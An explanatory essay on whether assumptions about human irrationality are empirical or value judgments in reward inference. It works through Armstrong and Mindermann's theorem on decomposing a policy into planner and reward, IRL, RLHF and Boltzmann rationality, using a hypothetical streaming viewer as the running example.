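# Is a model of human irrationality an empirical hypothesis or a value judgment?

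## Inferring what people want from what they do

A model of human irrationality describes how often, and in what pattern, people choose options that serve them badly. Economists and computer scientists need such models because they often try to infer what people want from what they do. The simplest version is to infer that someone who takes an apple when they could have had a pear prefers the apple. Economists call this revealed preference, an idea that goes back to Paul Samuelson's work in 1938. Machine learning researchers now make the same kind of inference from clicks, car journeys and ratings of chatbot answers.

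People's mistakes make it hard to infer what they want from what they do. Anyone who tries has to assume something about those mistakes, and different assumptions lead to different conclusions about what people want. There is disagreement about what kind of assumption this is. It may be a psychological hypothesis, which experiments can support or refute, or it may be a judgment about what people ought to want, since calling a choice a mistake implies that the person should have chosen something else.

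### The four episodes

Ruth, a hypothetical viewer, says she wants to be asleep by eleven. Every night she watches four episodes of a series and goes to bed well after midnight. Her streaming service has autoplay, which starts the next episode unless she stops it.

Two models of Ruth fit these facts. On the impulse model, she wants sleep but gives in to the next episode when one ends. On the idle-talk model, she wants the episodes and doesn't mean much by her remarks about eleven o'clock. Both models predict that she will watch four episodes tonight and four tomorrow, and that she will go on talking about early nights. We have to discount her watching as evidence of what she wants if we accept the impulse model, and her remarks if we accept the idle-talk model.

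Suppose a software assistant runs Ruth's television and acts on an estimate of what she wants. It turns autoplay off if it uses the impulse model and queues the next episode if it uses the idle-talk model. A perfect forecast of her usual evenings would not help its designers choose between the models.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, define terms for describing cases like this. A reward function R assigns numbers to outcomes or actions, with higher numbers for those the person wants more. A policy π is a full description of what the person does in every situation, including situations that have not come up yet. The planner p is the process, including its errors, that turns the person's reward function into a policy, so p(R) = π. Any pair of planner and reward function that produces the observed policy is a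 decomposition of that policy.

Ruth's evenings have at least two decompositions. Let one reward function give 10 to a good night's sleep and 4 to more episodes, and pair it with a planner that always takes whichever reward arrives first. The episodes arrive tonight and the benefit of sleep arrives tomorrow, so Ruth watches. Let the other reward function swap the numbers, 4 for sleep and 10 for episodes, and pair it with a planner that always takes the larger reward. Ruth watches again. (Her talk about sleep needs an extra clause in each planner, which is easy to add.)

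Observing Ruth in more situations, such as on holiday or on the night before an early flight, would rule out some pairs, perhaps including both of these crude ones. But Armstrong and Mindermann proved that even complete knowledge of an agent's policy does not determine its reward function. Choosing between decompositions that fit the behaviour equally well requires what they call a normative assumption.

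### Two methods that need a planner

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function, and the machine finds by trial and error a policy that earns a lot of reward. This works well for chess, where a win can score 1 and a loss −1, but much less well for scrambling an egg, because nobody knows quite what reward function to write. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the inverse method in 2000, and Rawat and Rust (2026) survey later work in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The largest published application they know of is in Google Maps. From 110 million trips, its developers estimated a reward function with 360 million parameters for how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and the resulting recommendations improved route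 quality by 16 to 24 percent. The approach Rawat and Rust describe assumes that people choose so as to maximise expected reward. Under that assumption, a driver who takes a slow road every day out of habit appears to like something about it.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI on a reward function inferred from people's comparisons of its outputs. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) describes the standard loop. A language model already trained on a large body of text writes two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one. Engineers use many such picks to train a second network, the reward model, to score answers so that the gap between two scores predicts which answer people pick. They then train the language model further to write answers that score highly.

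Getting from scores to picks requires an assumption about how people choose, usually Boltzmann rationality: people are more likely to choose better options, and do so more reliably as the difference grows. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), the standard approach treats every departure from the reward function as uniform random noise and does not account for systematic bias. If raters consistently preferred confident answers to correct ones, a reward model fitted this way would treat confidence as something people want.

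Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, call the assumed link between preferences and behaviour a behavioural model. They note that the three standard models all amount to assuming that people act optimally, with some noise. They expect almost any behavioural model to be misspecified, meaning that it does not contain the process that produced the data. Omitting the model does not solve the problem. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) points out that many pairs of planner and reward function can explain the same behaviour, so the inference has no single answer until someone assumes a planner.

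Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, compare the task to sonar. A submarine's instruments record how long a sound takes to come back. To turn that time into a distance, the crew needs physics, because the speed of sound in water varies with temperature, pressure and salinity. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that inferring what people have in mind from their behaviour similarly requires psychology. More behavioural data can't replace it, they argue, because better predictions of what people do don't by themselves improve those inferences. The comparison is imperfect because an engineer who doubts a sonar model can measure the distance to the rock some other way, while nobody can independently measure Ruth's reward function. Human values, as the AI researchers Steinhardt and Evans stress, are never directly observed.

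### Empirical claims and value judgments

An assumption is empirical if some possible observation would count against it. It is a value judgment if it settles what someone ought to want, or what counts as good for them.

Part of the impulse model is plainly empirical. It implies something about what happens in Ruth when an episode ends, and psychologists have studied people like her. *Bedtime procrastination* (Kroese, De Ridder and colleagues, 2014) introduced that term for failing to go to bed at the intended time when no outside circumstance prevents it. The prevailing explanation was a lack of self-control. *Why Don’t You Go to Bed on Time?* (Kühnel, Syrek and Dreher, 2018) tested this explanation. Over five working days, 108 employees rated their willpower before going to bed and reported the next morning whether they had stayed up later than they meant to. If exhausted self-control causes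 late nights, they should cluster on evenings when willpower is low. The employees reported slightly less procrastination on those evenings. The correlation between willpower and delay was small (0.17, across each person's own evenings), and worn-out people may simply fall asleep sooner. Still, the self-control explanation predicted a negative correlation, so it is an empirical assumption that data like these can count against.

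People also stay up for different reasons, and they can report some of them. *Why we postpone sleep* (Suh, 2026) discusses a diary study by Kok and colleagues in which college students went to bed later than they intended on 54 percent of nights. The reason they gave most often was losing track of time (32.6 percent), followed by wanting time to themselves (20 percent). A student who loses track of time looks much like Ruth as the impulse model describes her, but one who wants time to herself fits neither model well, because she may mean what she says about sleep and also want that time.

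No diary establishes whether that hour was worth it, and an experiment on autoplay itself leaves the same question open. *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) describes an experiment with 76 American Netflix users, half of whom turned autoplay off for between 10 and 17 days. They watched 21 minutes less a day than the control group, but this doesn't show whether they had wanted those 21 minutes. About half of those who had turned autoplay off planned to turn it back on, often because it was convenient; about a third planned to leave it off, and the rest were undecided. The paper places autoplay among "attention capture damaging patterns". The word "damaging" adds a judgment about which viewing was bad for the viewer, which a count of minutes cannot supply.

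Some researchers make this kind of judgment explicitly. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) ask whether a host should refill a bowl of potato chips that a party guest has nearly finished. They model the guest as two selves, an impulsive one that reaches for the next chip and a forward-looking one with a target number of chips in mind. They grant that one could say the guest simply has two inconsistent sets of preferences, but they choose to treat the forward-looking self's preferences as the person's actual ones. They then calculate whether a platform makes its users better or worse off from that self's point of view. An experiment might show that people have two such systems, but it would not show which one the host should serve.

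So a single assumption can be partly an empirical hypothesis and partly a value judgment. In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, the philosopher Anna Alexandrova (2018) describes a closely related case, which she calls a mixed claim. This is an empirical hypothesis about a causal or statistical relation in which the definition of at least one variable presupposes a value judgment. One of her examples is "Long commutes are associated with lower well-being". Researchers can gather evidence for it, but only after they have taken a position on what well-being is. "Autoplay makes Ruth choose badly more often" is similar, because cameras and logs can establish whether she chooses badly more often only after someone has decided which choices are bad.

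The philosopher Ernest Nagel thought scientists could keep empirical and value judgments apart. Alexandrova takes from him a distinction between appraising, which means endorsing an ideal and judging whether something meets it, and estimating, which means judging how far something shows the features of a given ideal, regardless of who endorses it. A psychologist could estimate how closely Ruth's evenings match the plan she makes at noon without believing that she ought to follow it. Alexandrova replies that some claims in the social and medical sciences should still mix empirical and value judgments. In any case, the designers of an assistant that controls the autoplay setting need more than an estimate, because they must also decide whether the assistant should serve the noon plan.

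Value judgments can still rest on good or bad reasons, and people can revise them when they learn more. Elizabeth Anderson, in *Uses of Value Judgments in Science* (2004), asks which facts count as evidence for them. For example, if Ruth tried two weeks of early nights and found them flat and lonely, she would have some reason to doubt that early nights were good for her. Alexandrova wants scientists to state the value judgments in their measures openly, check whether those judgments hold up when people disagree, and consult the people concerned.

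### Noise, bias and mistakes

Researchers who model human error make three kinds of assumptions. One kind is about noise, the random variation in what people choose. Ruth might watch three episodes one night and five the next for no reason related to what she wants. In the example, though, she watches exactly four every time, which noise does little to explain. A researcher who had only her viewing to go on, and allowed only for random error, would probably conclude that she wants to watch four episodes.

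Another kind is about bias, a systematic departure of choices from a stated standard of rational choice. The AI researcher Rohin Shah gave an example in a 2020 interview with Daniel Filan. Someone prefers two chocolates in thirty-one days to one chocolate in thirty days. After thirty days, the same person would rather have one chocolate immediately than wait a day for two. This is a bias if the standard is that a preference between two options should not flip merely because their dates have come closer. Ruth may have the same bias if at noon she would choose sleep over a fourth episode, but at 11:45 that night she chooses the episode.

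The remaining kind marks particular choices as mistakes, such as Ruth's fourth episode on Tuesday. "Mistake" has two easily confused meanings. The choice may have failed Ruth's own aims, or it may have failed a standard that applies to her whether or not she accepts it, such as a doctor's view of how much sleep an adult needs. Someone who removes the late episodes from Ruth's viewing log before fitting a reward function to the rest is relying on one of these meanings. The result depends on that removal, because the remaining entries suggest that Ruth likes an episode or two and an early night.

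## Why behaviour alone cannot separate wants from errors

Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who already knows a person's whole policy and how the world responds to her actions. No log of Ruth's viewing, however long, could provide more information than that. This observer would learn nothing from another year of watching, but would still have to split the policy into a planner and a reward function.

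### Six decompositions of one policy

Suppose Ruth faces only two situations. The third episode has just ended, and autoplay is either on or off. In each situation, she can watch another episode or go to bed. Her whole policy is to watch when autoplay is on and go to bed when it is off. A reward function is then four numbers, one for each action in each situation. Armstrong and Mindermann allow any numbers from −1 to 1.

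Here are six decompositions of that policy. The last column shows when Ruth makes a mistake, meaning she fails her own aims, if the reward function in that row describes those aims correctly.

| Name | Planner | Autoplay on: watch / bed | Autoplay off: watch / bed | Mistaken when autoplay is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impulse | Watches if autoplay is on, whatever the rewards; otherwise takes the better action | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | on |
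| Inertia | Goes to bed if autoplay is off, whatever the rewards; otherwise takes the better action | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | off |
| Indifferent | Follows the policy, whatever the rewards | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | never |
| Greedy | Takes the action with the higher immediate reward | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | never |
| Anti-greedy | Takes the action with the lower immediate reward | −1 / 0 | 0 / −1 | on or off |
| Negated impulse | Watches if autoplay is on, whatever the rewards; otherwise takes the worse action | 0 / −1 | 0 / −1 | off |

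A psychologist might take either of the first two rows seriously. In the impulse row, Ruth wants sleep, but autoplay keeps her watching. In the inertia row, she wants the episode but can't be bothered to reach for the remote. The two rows differ on what she wants and which of her evenings went wrong.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove in Theorem 1 that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and output the policy. Whatever four numbers are in the table, they are compatible with a planner that has Ruth watch when autoplay is on and go to bed when it is off. The theorem also shows that any planner able to produce the policy produces it from some reward function, so her behaviour rules out only planners that can't produce it, such as one that always sends her to bed.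 It doesn't rule out any reward function.

If the table can contain only 0s and 1s, there are 16 possible reward functions. Ruth has four possible policies, and a planner assigns one of them to each reward function, so there are 4<sup>16</sup> planners, about 4.3 billion. For each reward function, exactly a quarter of the planners yield the policy she has. An observer who starts by treating all planners as equally likely will therefore consider each reward function as probable after learning her whole policy as before. To learn anything about her reward function from her policy, the observer has to start by assuming that some planners are more likely than others.

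Armstrong and Mindermann call the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy rows degenerate because they fit the behaviour, but nobody would accept them as an account of a person. Each can be constructed mechanically from the policy. In the indifferent row, the planner follows the policy and Ruth wants nothing. The greedy planner maximises a reward function that assigns 1 to whatever she does and 0 to anything else, so she is perfectly rational and wants exactly what she gets. The anti-greedy planner minimises the negative of that reward function, so she hates everything she does and always picks what she hates most.

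The same trick works on non-degenerate decompositions. If we flip the sign of every reward and the planner flips it back before acting, the behaviour stays the same. In symbols, (−p)(−R) = p(R). The last row applies this to the impulse row, so in the last row Ruth dreads sleep.

An assistant that acted on these reward functions could follow any of the four possible policies, depending on the row. It would send her to bed every night if it used the impulse row, and keep her up every night if it used the inertia or negated row. It would leave her alone if it used the greedy row, and reverse everything she does if it used the anti-greedy row.

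Inverse reinforcement learning has milder ambiguities too. For example, doubling every reward leaves a person's preferences unchanged. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that even when the researcher assumes the right choice rule, behaviour determines the reward function only up to a "state-dependent potential", roughly a bonus that the person gets for entering a situation and loses on leaving it. These ambiguities don't affect which behaviour is optimal in the environment at hand, and researchers can remove some of them by watching people in more environments. Watching Ruth in more environments can't distinguish between the rows in the table, because the policy already specifies what she does in all of them.

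### How badly an assistant could do

Regret, in the technical sense, is the reward someone could have had minus the reward they got. Suppose an assistant chooses for Ruth on two evenings, one with autoplay on and one with it off. If rewards range from −1 to 1, its choice can lose her at most 2 in reward each evening, so the total regret is at most 4. Any fixed rule could produce a regret of 4, because her reward function might give −1 to each action the rule picks and 1 to each alternative. Tossing a coin each evening limits the expected regret to 2.

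No method can guarantee a regret below half of the worst possible, because whatever the assistant does, some reward function makes its regret at least that large. Armstrong and Mindermann take this general result from Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. The proof pairs each reward function with its negative. Take the reward function with the widest gap between the best and worst totals, here 2 and −2, and suppose the assistant's choices yield a total of v. Its regret is 2 − v. Under the negated reward function, the same choices yield −v and the best possible total is still 2, so the regret is 2 + v. The two regrets add up to 4, the worst possible regret, so at least one of them must be 2 or more. A two-state example in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives the same result. The true reward function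 rewards being in one of the states, and an agent that doesn't know which one can do no better than alternate, losing half the attainable value.

Everitt and colleagues consider a robot whose reward signal may be faulty. If it gets a high reading in the shower, either showers are good or the sensor is broken, and the robot can't tell which. They don't find their result surprising, since allowing every possible fault leaves no connection between the reading and the truth. Their positive results assume that designers have secured some situations against faults and that only a limited number of the others are faulty. For Ruth, that would mean deciding in advance that her choices on certain evenings are trustworthy.

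### Why preferring simpler hypotheses does not help

The indifferent planner looks like cheating. Scientists constantly face many hypotheses that fit their data, and they prefer the simpler ones, a habit known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the thing in question. One would expect this to penalise a planner that merely recites a policy. But here is the indifferent decomposition as a program:

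```
def policy(autoplay):
    return "watch" if autoplay else "bed"

def planner(reward):        # ignores the reward function
    return policy

def reward(autoplay, action):
    return 0
```

For a real person, the first function would be enormously long, but the other two would stay as they are. Any other decomposition must also contain the information in the first function, because running its planner on its reward function has to reproduce the same policy. The greedy decomposition is nearly as short. Its reward function calls the policy and returns 1 if the action matches, and its planner loops over the actions to find the one with the highest reward.

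To turn this into a theorem, Armstrong and Mindermann need a condition on the programming language. Without one, a language could output any chosen decomposition from the one-character program "0" and need a million characters for every other decomposition. Switching languages changes complexities by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. So they call a language c-reasonable if it takes at most c extra bits to convert any decomposition into its indifferent, greedy or anti-greedy counterpart, or into its own negation. They leave to intuition how small c must be, and what makes a language reasonable is a long-standing open problem. Still, the conversions need only a loop, a comparison and a couple of minus signs, so it would be odd for a language to need many extra bits for them.

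Converting the shortest decomposition that fits the policy into any of the three degenerate ones adds at most c bits, so all three lie within c bits of the minimum (Proposition 7). Any decomposition and its negation also differ in length by at most c bits (Proposition 8), because negating adds at most c bits and negating again restores the original. This holds for the decomposition we would endorse too.

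Occam's razor still fails if simplicity is measured differently. If the measure also counts running time, the indifferent planner runs as fast as the policy. The greedy planner is slower because it runs the policy once for every available action, but a planner with access to the reward function's source code can avoid this repetition. Requiring only the reward function to be simple favours the indifferent decomposition, whose reward function is zero everywhere, while requiring only the planner to be simple favours the greedy one. Requiring the two to be about equally complex excludes the degenerate decompositions in the table, but a hybrid that is indifferent in some situations and greedy in the rest can satisfy this requirement.

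Decompositions within c bits of each other can still differ greatly in probability. On the usual way of converting complexity into probability, each extra bit halves a hypothesis's weight, so a difference of ten bits is a factor of 1,024. The two propositions leave it possible that the right decomposition is up to c bits shorter than its rivals, in which case Occam's razor would favour it. The razor fails only if the right decomposition is longer than its rivals.

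### Is the sensible decomposition more complex?

Armstrong and Mindermann think that a reasonable decomposition, meaning one that agrees with human judgments about rationality, is not close to the minimum complexity. They state this as Conjecture 9 but haven't proved it, and they describe their arguments for it as mostly qualitative.

The argument for the conjecture starts from how detailed human biases are. In an experiment by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, an effect called anchoring. A full decomposition of behaviour into wants and errors is long because it has to specify how strong the effect is for each person and product, including why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. But the policy is also long, since it specifies what each person will pay after hearing each number, and the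 conjecture is about the difference in length between the decomposition and the policy.

Their next argument, from disagreement, is better. Miller found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Slovic and Tversky studied the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people violate expected utility theory. They found that people disagreed about the rational answer, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If two judges could know the same policy and endorse different decompositions, then their endorsements depend on something besides the policy. This doesn't show how much extra information they depend on, or that every decomposition people endorse is much longer than the shortest one.

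Finally, they point out that thinkers have looked for a simple way to infer wants from behaviour for thousands of years without finding one. I would count this as weak evidence that no simple way exists if anyone had ever had a complete human policy to work from, but nobody has.

Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, restate the argument in terms of entropy, a measure of an observer's uncertainty. They write H(R, p) > H(π), meaning that the planner and reward function together hold more information than the policy. With the 16 reward functions and 4.3 billion planners above, all equally likely, the left side is 36 bits and the right side is 2. Learning the policy removes 2 bits of uncertainty and leaves 34, including all 4 bits about the reward function. The inequality holds whenever more than one decomposition fits, so it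 repeats Theorem 1 and doesn't show which decomposition has the shortest program.

A stronger version of the argument depends on what one can compute from a decomposition. A sensible decomposition yields both the person's policy and a map of her mistakes, which shows how far she falls short of her aims in each situation. The degenerate decompositions yield only trivial maps, as the last column of the table shows. A program for the sensible decomposition must therefore contain both the policy and the map, which normally makes it longer than a program for a degenerate one.

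The exception is when the second picture is easy to reconstruct from the first, and defenders of the razor can say that this is the case here. Perhaps human brains contain something like wants and a faulty planner, and the shortest program that generates human behaviour works by running the planner on the wants. The sensible decomposition would then need no longer a program than the policy does, and the degenerate ones, which have to contain the policy, would need a slightly longer one. Propositions 7 and 8 do not rule this out. Nobody has found such a reconstruction, which is weak evidence against there being one, but Conjecture 9 remains open.

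### The comparison with physics

The same defenders also reply that the argument would discredit physics too. Physicists divide the history of the universe into laws and initial conditions. One could instead leave the laws empty and put the entire history into the initial conditions, or write laws that dictate the history whatever the initial conditions were. Both constructions are about as short as the best physical theory, for the same reason that the indifferent planner is about as short as the policy. Yet few people conclude from this that simplicity is useless in physics.

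*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares general relativity with a rival theory that makes identical predictions. No data will ever change the relative probability of the two, but for practical purposes this doesn't matter, because an engineer could use either. Two decompositions of Ruth's policy also make identical predictions, but the choice between them matters because an assistant acts on the reward function instead of using the decomposition to predict. The reward functions in the impulse and inertia rows would lead it to do opposite things.

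Physicists do ask some questions that depend on the division, such as what would have happened if the initial conditions had been different. The matching question about Ruth is what she would do if she wanted something else. Under the impulse planner, she would watch every evening if she came to want the episodes, and under the inertia planner, she would be in bed every evening if she came to want sleep. So the planners differ in principle, but a test would require knowing that her wants had changed and her planner hadn't.

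Even if the defenders are right that the shortest program for human behaviour contains a recognisable reward function, an assistant's designers would still have to adopt the rule that this function describes what the person wants. That rule selects one decomposition over others that fit the behaviour equally well, so the defenders' appeal to simplicity still depends on a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. The assumption isn't obviously a good one. If the idle-talk model of Ruth were a few bits shorter than the impulse model, that would be a strange reason to decide she doesn't mean what she says about sleep.

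### Regret, answers and labelled examples

People constantly attribute wants and errors to each other, and they often agree on which is which. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observing behaviour alone. The practical task is to find some of these assumptions that a machine could use.

Expressed regret, in the everyday sense, is one candidate. Suppose Ruth says she should have gone to bed on mornings after autoplay, and says nothing on other mornings. Her remark is more behaviour, and every row of the table can explain it with an extra clause in the planner. But if we assume that expressed regret is accurate, only the impulse and anti-greedy rows fit, because only they make bed the better action when autoplay is on. If we also assume that her silence on other mornings means she was content, that rules out the anti-greedy row too.

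Expressed regret isn't always accurate. Some people express it out of politeness, and others regret whatever they choose. Anyone who treats regret as evidence of error has to specify when it counts, and the more exceptions this assumption needs, the harder it is to write down.

Asking people directly runs into similar trouble, because they lie and can be as biased in describing their choices as in making them. Having other people label statements as true or false doesn't solve this, because the labels are also human answers. Reading all the psychology ever written wouldn't help by itself either. Armstrong (2020) points out in *Learning human preferences* that one of the simplest ways to account for both a person and those writings is to treat the person as always rational and the writings as mere speech acts, like a dishonest politician's speech.

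Armstrong hopes that a few labelled examples would be enough to get started. An algorithm told that anchoring is a bias and that people are at least weakly rational might learn the categories well enough to use psychology papers as information about wants and errors. In his pessimistic scenario, it never gets that far. He argues that anchoring is formally very close to a matter of taste and quite unlike hindsight bias or racial bias, so a few examples may not show where the boundary between wants and errors lies. The algorithm would then misclassify cases the labels didn't cover, as would a more intelligent one.

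In a comment on the essay, Sammy Martin proposes comparing what people do with what they approve of, since the differences might reveal the bias. For instance, people discount the future less in what they approve of than in what they do. The comparison could reduce the number of labels an algorithm needs, but it still assumes that Ruth wants the same things on the sofa at midnight as she does when answering a questionnaire at noon.

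Gorman and Armstrong say that programmers also add such assumptions without noticing when they correct "obvious errors" or label data. Their simulation of a video recommender shows how much can depend on a label. Each video has five features that appeal to preferences, such as genre and storyline, and five that exploit irrationalities, such as cliffhangers. The probability that a user finishes a video is exp(−Δ<sub>R</sub>² − Δ<sub>p</sub>²), where Δ<sub>R</sub> and Δ<sub>p</sub> measure the mismatch between user and video on the two sets of features. Both sets enter the formula in the same way, so no one could tell from viewing records which set is which.

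The results, however, depend on what is labelled a preference and what is labelled an irrationality. When a system that knows everything about its users picks the video they are most likely to finish, they finish it about 77 percent of the time but end up worse off, with an average reward of about −2.4. When a system picks the video they would most prefer, they finish it about 46 percent of the time and get an average reward of about +3. If the labels were swapped, users would finish the first system's picks just as often, but the second system would pick videos to satisfy what had previously been labelled irrationalities.

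### Looking inside the chooser

A policy describes only inputs and outputs. Two people with the same policy might have quite different mental processes, so perhaps researchers should examine those processes.

Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which opposite wants lead to the same action. Alice is playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, and only an unlikely pair of tens would let Bob beat her, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls. She may want the money and be judging by the cards, which suggest that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and be judging by his manner, which suggests that he will probably win. The two reward functions are exact negatives of each other in this hand, and both lead her to call. We could tell them apart by looking at her algorithm. In one version, it estimates her chance of winning from the cards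 and calls if the chance is above one half. In the other, it estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half.

Reading the algorithm that way depends on knowing that the variable labelled as her chance of winning really represents that chance. Programmers label the variables in software, but the parts of a brain have no labels, so somebody has to work out what each one represents.

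Even a full understanding of an agent's mechanism can leave open what the agent wants. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, an essay from 2017, describes an agent whose entire algorithm is to press one button until an outsider presses a switch marked X, then press a second button until the outsider presses X again. The agent may want to press the first button, and X overrides it, as coercive brain surgery might. It may want to press the second, and X frees it from a tiresome obligation. Or X may change what it enjoys. Ruth's two-situation policy has the same form, with autoplay in place of X.

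Real brains have far more structure than that, and it could help separate wants from errors. If neuroscientists found one system that tracked how good Ruth expected tomorrow to be and another that started the next episode regardless, few people would still defend the greedy row. Rejecting it would rely on the assumption that a person's wants are whatever plays a certain role in the mechanism. Such an assumption can be very simple even when the wants are complicated. A short program could scan an agent's code for a component that scores outcomes and another that uses those scores to pick actions, then report the first as the reward function. It would work on many artificial agents, even those with elaborate scores, but it would find nothing in a human brain, which isn't laid out so neatly.

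People may have no separate component that holds their preferences. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* argues that having preferences is an interpretation people place on an agent, and that it feels like a plain fact only because humans instinctively interpret each other in the same way. If so, researchers who looked inside a person would find many parts and would have to decide which of them an assistant should serve. They would still need an added assumption, now about which parts of the mechanism count as wanting, but evidence about brains could at least narrow the options.

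### What current methods assume

Most work on inferring rewards assumes enough about the planner to get an answer. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the usual assumption that people act almost optimally throughout. It considers someone who is still finding out what she likes, such as a viewer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers.

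Inferring what a person wants from her choices requires some assumption about how she learns. If her average regret per choice shrinks towards zero over time, an observer can learn which option is best for her by predicting that it is the one she chose last, but no method is guaranteed to recover how much she wants each option. If she is instead Boltzmann-rational about her own estimates of the rewards, and those estimates converge on the truth, an observer can recover the rewards themselves from how often she picks each option, given the rationality parameter and a fixed total for the rewards.

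The first assumption implies that if Ruth still watches four episodes a night after ten years, she wants to watch four. Under the impulse model, her regret never shrinks, and she could keep making the same mistake for another ten years.

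## Boltzmann rationality: the assumption that better options are chosen more often

Boltzmann rationality is the usual planner in work that infers rewards from choices. It makes the probability of choosing an option c proportional to exp(β × R(c)), where R(c) is the option's reward and β is the rationality parameter. With only two options, A and B, the formula becomes:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (R(A) − R(B))))

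At β = 0, a person picks at random. As β grows, she picks the better option more often, and in the limit she always picks it. With β = 1, she picks the better option 73 percent of the time if it is better by 1, 88 percent if it is better by 2, and more than 99 percent if it is better by 5.

The rule comes from psychology, although its name comes from physics. In 1959, R. Duncan Luce proposed that every option has a positive value, and that people choose each option with a probability equal to its share of the total value on offer. For example, people choose an option worth 3 over an option worth 1 three times out of four. If the value of an option is exp(β × R), Luce's rule is the Boltzmann formula. In *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization* (2014), Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer treat Luce's rule as a model of someone who is trying to choose well with limited attention or cognitive ability.

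The economist Daniel McFadden derived the same formula in the 1970s without assuming that anyone makes errors. He recalled in ACCESS Magazine that he drew on psychological work by Thurstone, Marschak and Luce. But in his model, every commuter takes the option with the highest utility. Part of that utility depends on things the researcher can measure, such as fares and travel times, and the rest is personal and hidden. If the hidden parts vary independently and follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the share of commuters who take each option follows the Boltzmann formula. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), the probabilities express the analyst's lack of information, whereas psychologists had treated individual choice as inherently probabilistic.

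These derivations differ on whether people are making mistakes. Suppose 27 percent of commuters take a slow bus when a faster one costs the same. If people choose noisily, some of them chose badly. If McFadden's assumptions hold, they all took the bus they liked best, for reasons the researcher doesn't know. Repeated choices help a little in telling the two accounts apart. Gul and colleagues cite an experiment in which 11 of 12 people chose differently when the same options came up again, so fixed hidden tastes can't be the whole explanation, though tastes could have shifted between choices.

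### What a 73 percent choice rate reveals

Suppose Ruth picks a thriller over a comedy on 73 percent of evenings. Solving the formula gives β × (R(thriller) − R(comedy)) = ln(0.73 / 0.27), which is about 1. Many pairs of numbers have a product of 1:

| β | R(thriller) − R(comedy) | Description of Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Prefers thrillers and chooses fairly reliably |
| 2 | 0.5 | Prefers thrillers half as much and chooses more reliably |
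| 0.1 | 10 | Strongly prefers thrillers and chooses carelessly |
| −1 | −1 | Prefers comedies and usually picks what she likes less |

More evenings would give a better estimate of the product, but neither more evenings nor more films would separate its two factors. Every choice probability stays the same if we multiply all the rewards by a number and divide β by that number, or if we add a constant to every reward. This is why Abdel Sadek and colleagues' observer needed both β and a fixed total for the rewards. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) mostly omits β, because rescaling the rewards has the same effect.

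As long as β is positive, its size often doesn't matter. An assistant that picks films for Ruth alone should choose the thriller under any of the first three rows. But suppose she watches with a flatmate who picks the comedy 88 percent of the time, which makes his product 2 in favour of the comedy. An assistant that assumes β = 1 for both of them and adds up their rewards will play the comedy. If it keeps β = 1 for Ruth but assumes β = 3 for him, the reward difference it infers for him falls from 2 to 2/3, and it will play the thriller. Their choices fit both assumptions equally well, so the assistant can't tell from those choices whether he cares more than Ruth or just chooses more consistently.

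The last row is the Boltzmann form of the negated-reward theorem from the previous section. Researchers exclude this case before they look at any data. McFadden's derivation makes β positive by assuming that everyone maximises utility, and machine learning researchers usually just restrict β to positive numbers. So when researchers report an estimated β of 0.8, they have assumed that it is positive, though the data may have determined its size, given some scale for the rewards.

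Data can provide evidence about the sign if someone else supplies the reward function. If an experimenter pays Ruth a dollar for every comedy and nothing for thrillers, and she understands the deal and cares only about the money, the experimenter can see whether she picks the better option more than half the time. People do pursue assigned aims better than chance in the experiments described below. This doesn't establish that they pursue their own aims better than chance. It is hard to believe that they don't in general, but the assumption is much less secure for particular choices, such as Ruth's at midnight.

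### Predictions that can fail

The Boltzmann rule makes predictions that data can refute, even though it doesn't let us separate β from the rewards. Suppose Ruth picks the thriller over the comedy 73 percent of the time, and the comedy over a documentary 73 percent of the time. The rule then predicts that she will pick the thriller over the documentary 88 percent of the time, because β times the difference in reward is 1 for each of the first two pairs and therefore 2 for the third. If she picks it only 75 percent of the time, the rule is wrong about her. All four rows of the table lead to the same prediction, so this test can't distinguish between them.

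The rule also implies that the odds between two options don't depend on what else is available, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives. In 1960, the economist Gerard Debreu pointed out a problem with this. Suppose a commuter is equally likely to choose either option when offered a red bus and a train, a blue bus and a train, or a red bus and a blue bus. Under the rule, all three must then have the same reward, so when all three are running she will take each a third of the time. Adding a second bus that differs only in colour has reduced the train's share from a half to a third. A commuter who doesn't care about colour would more plausibly keep taking the train about half the time.

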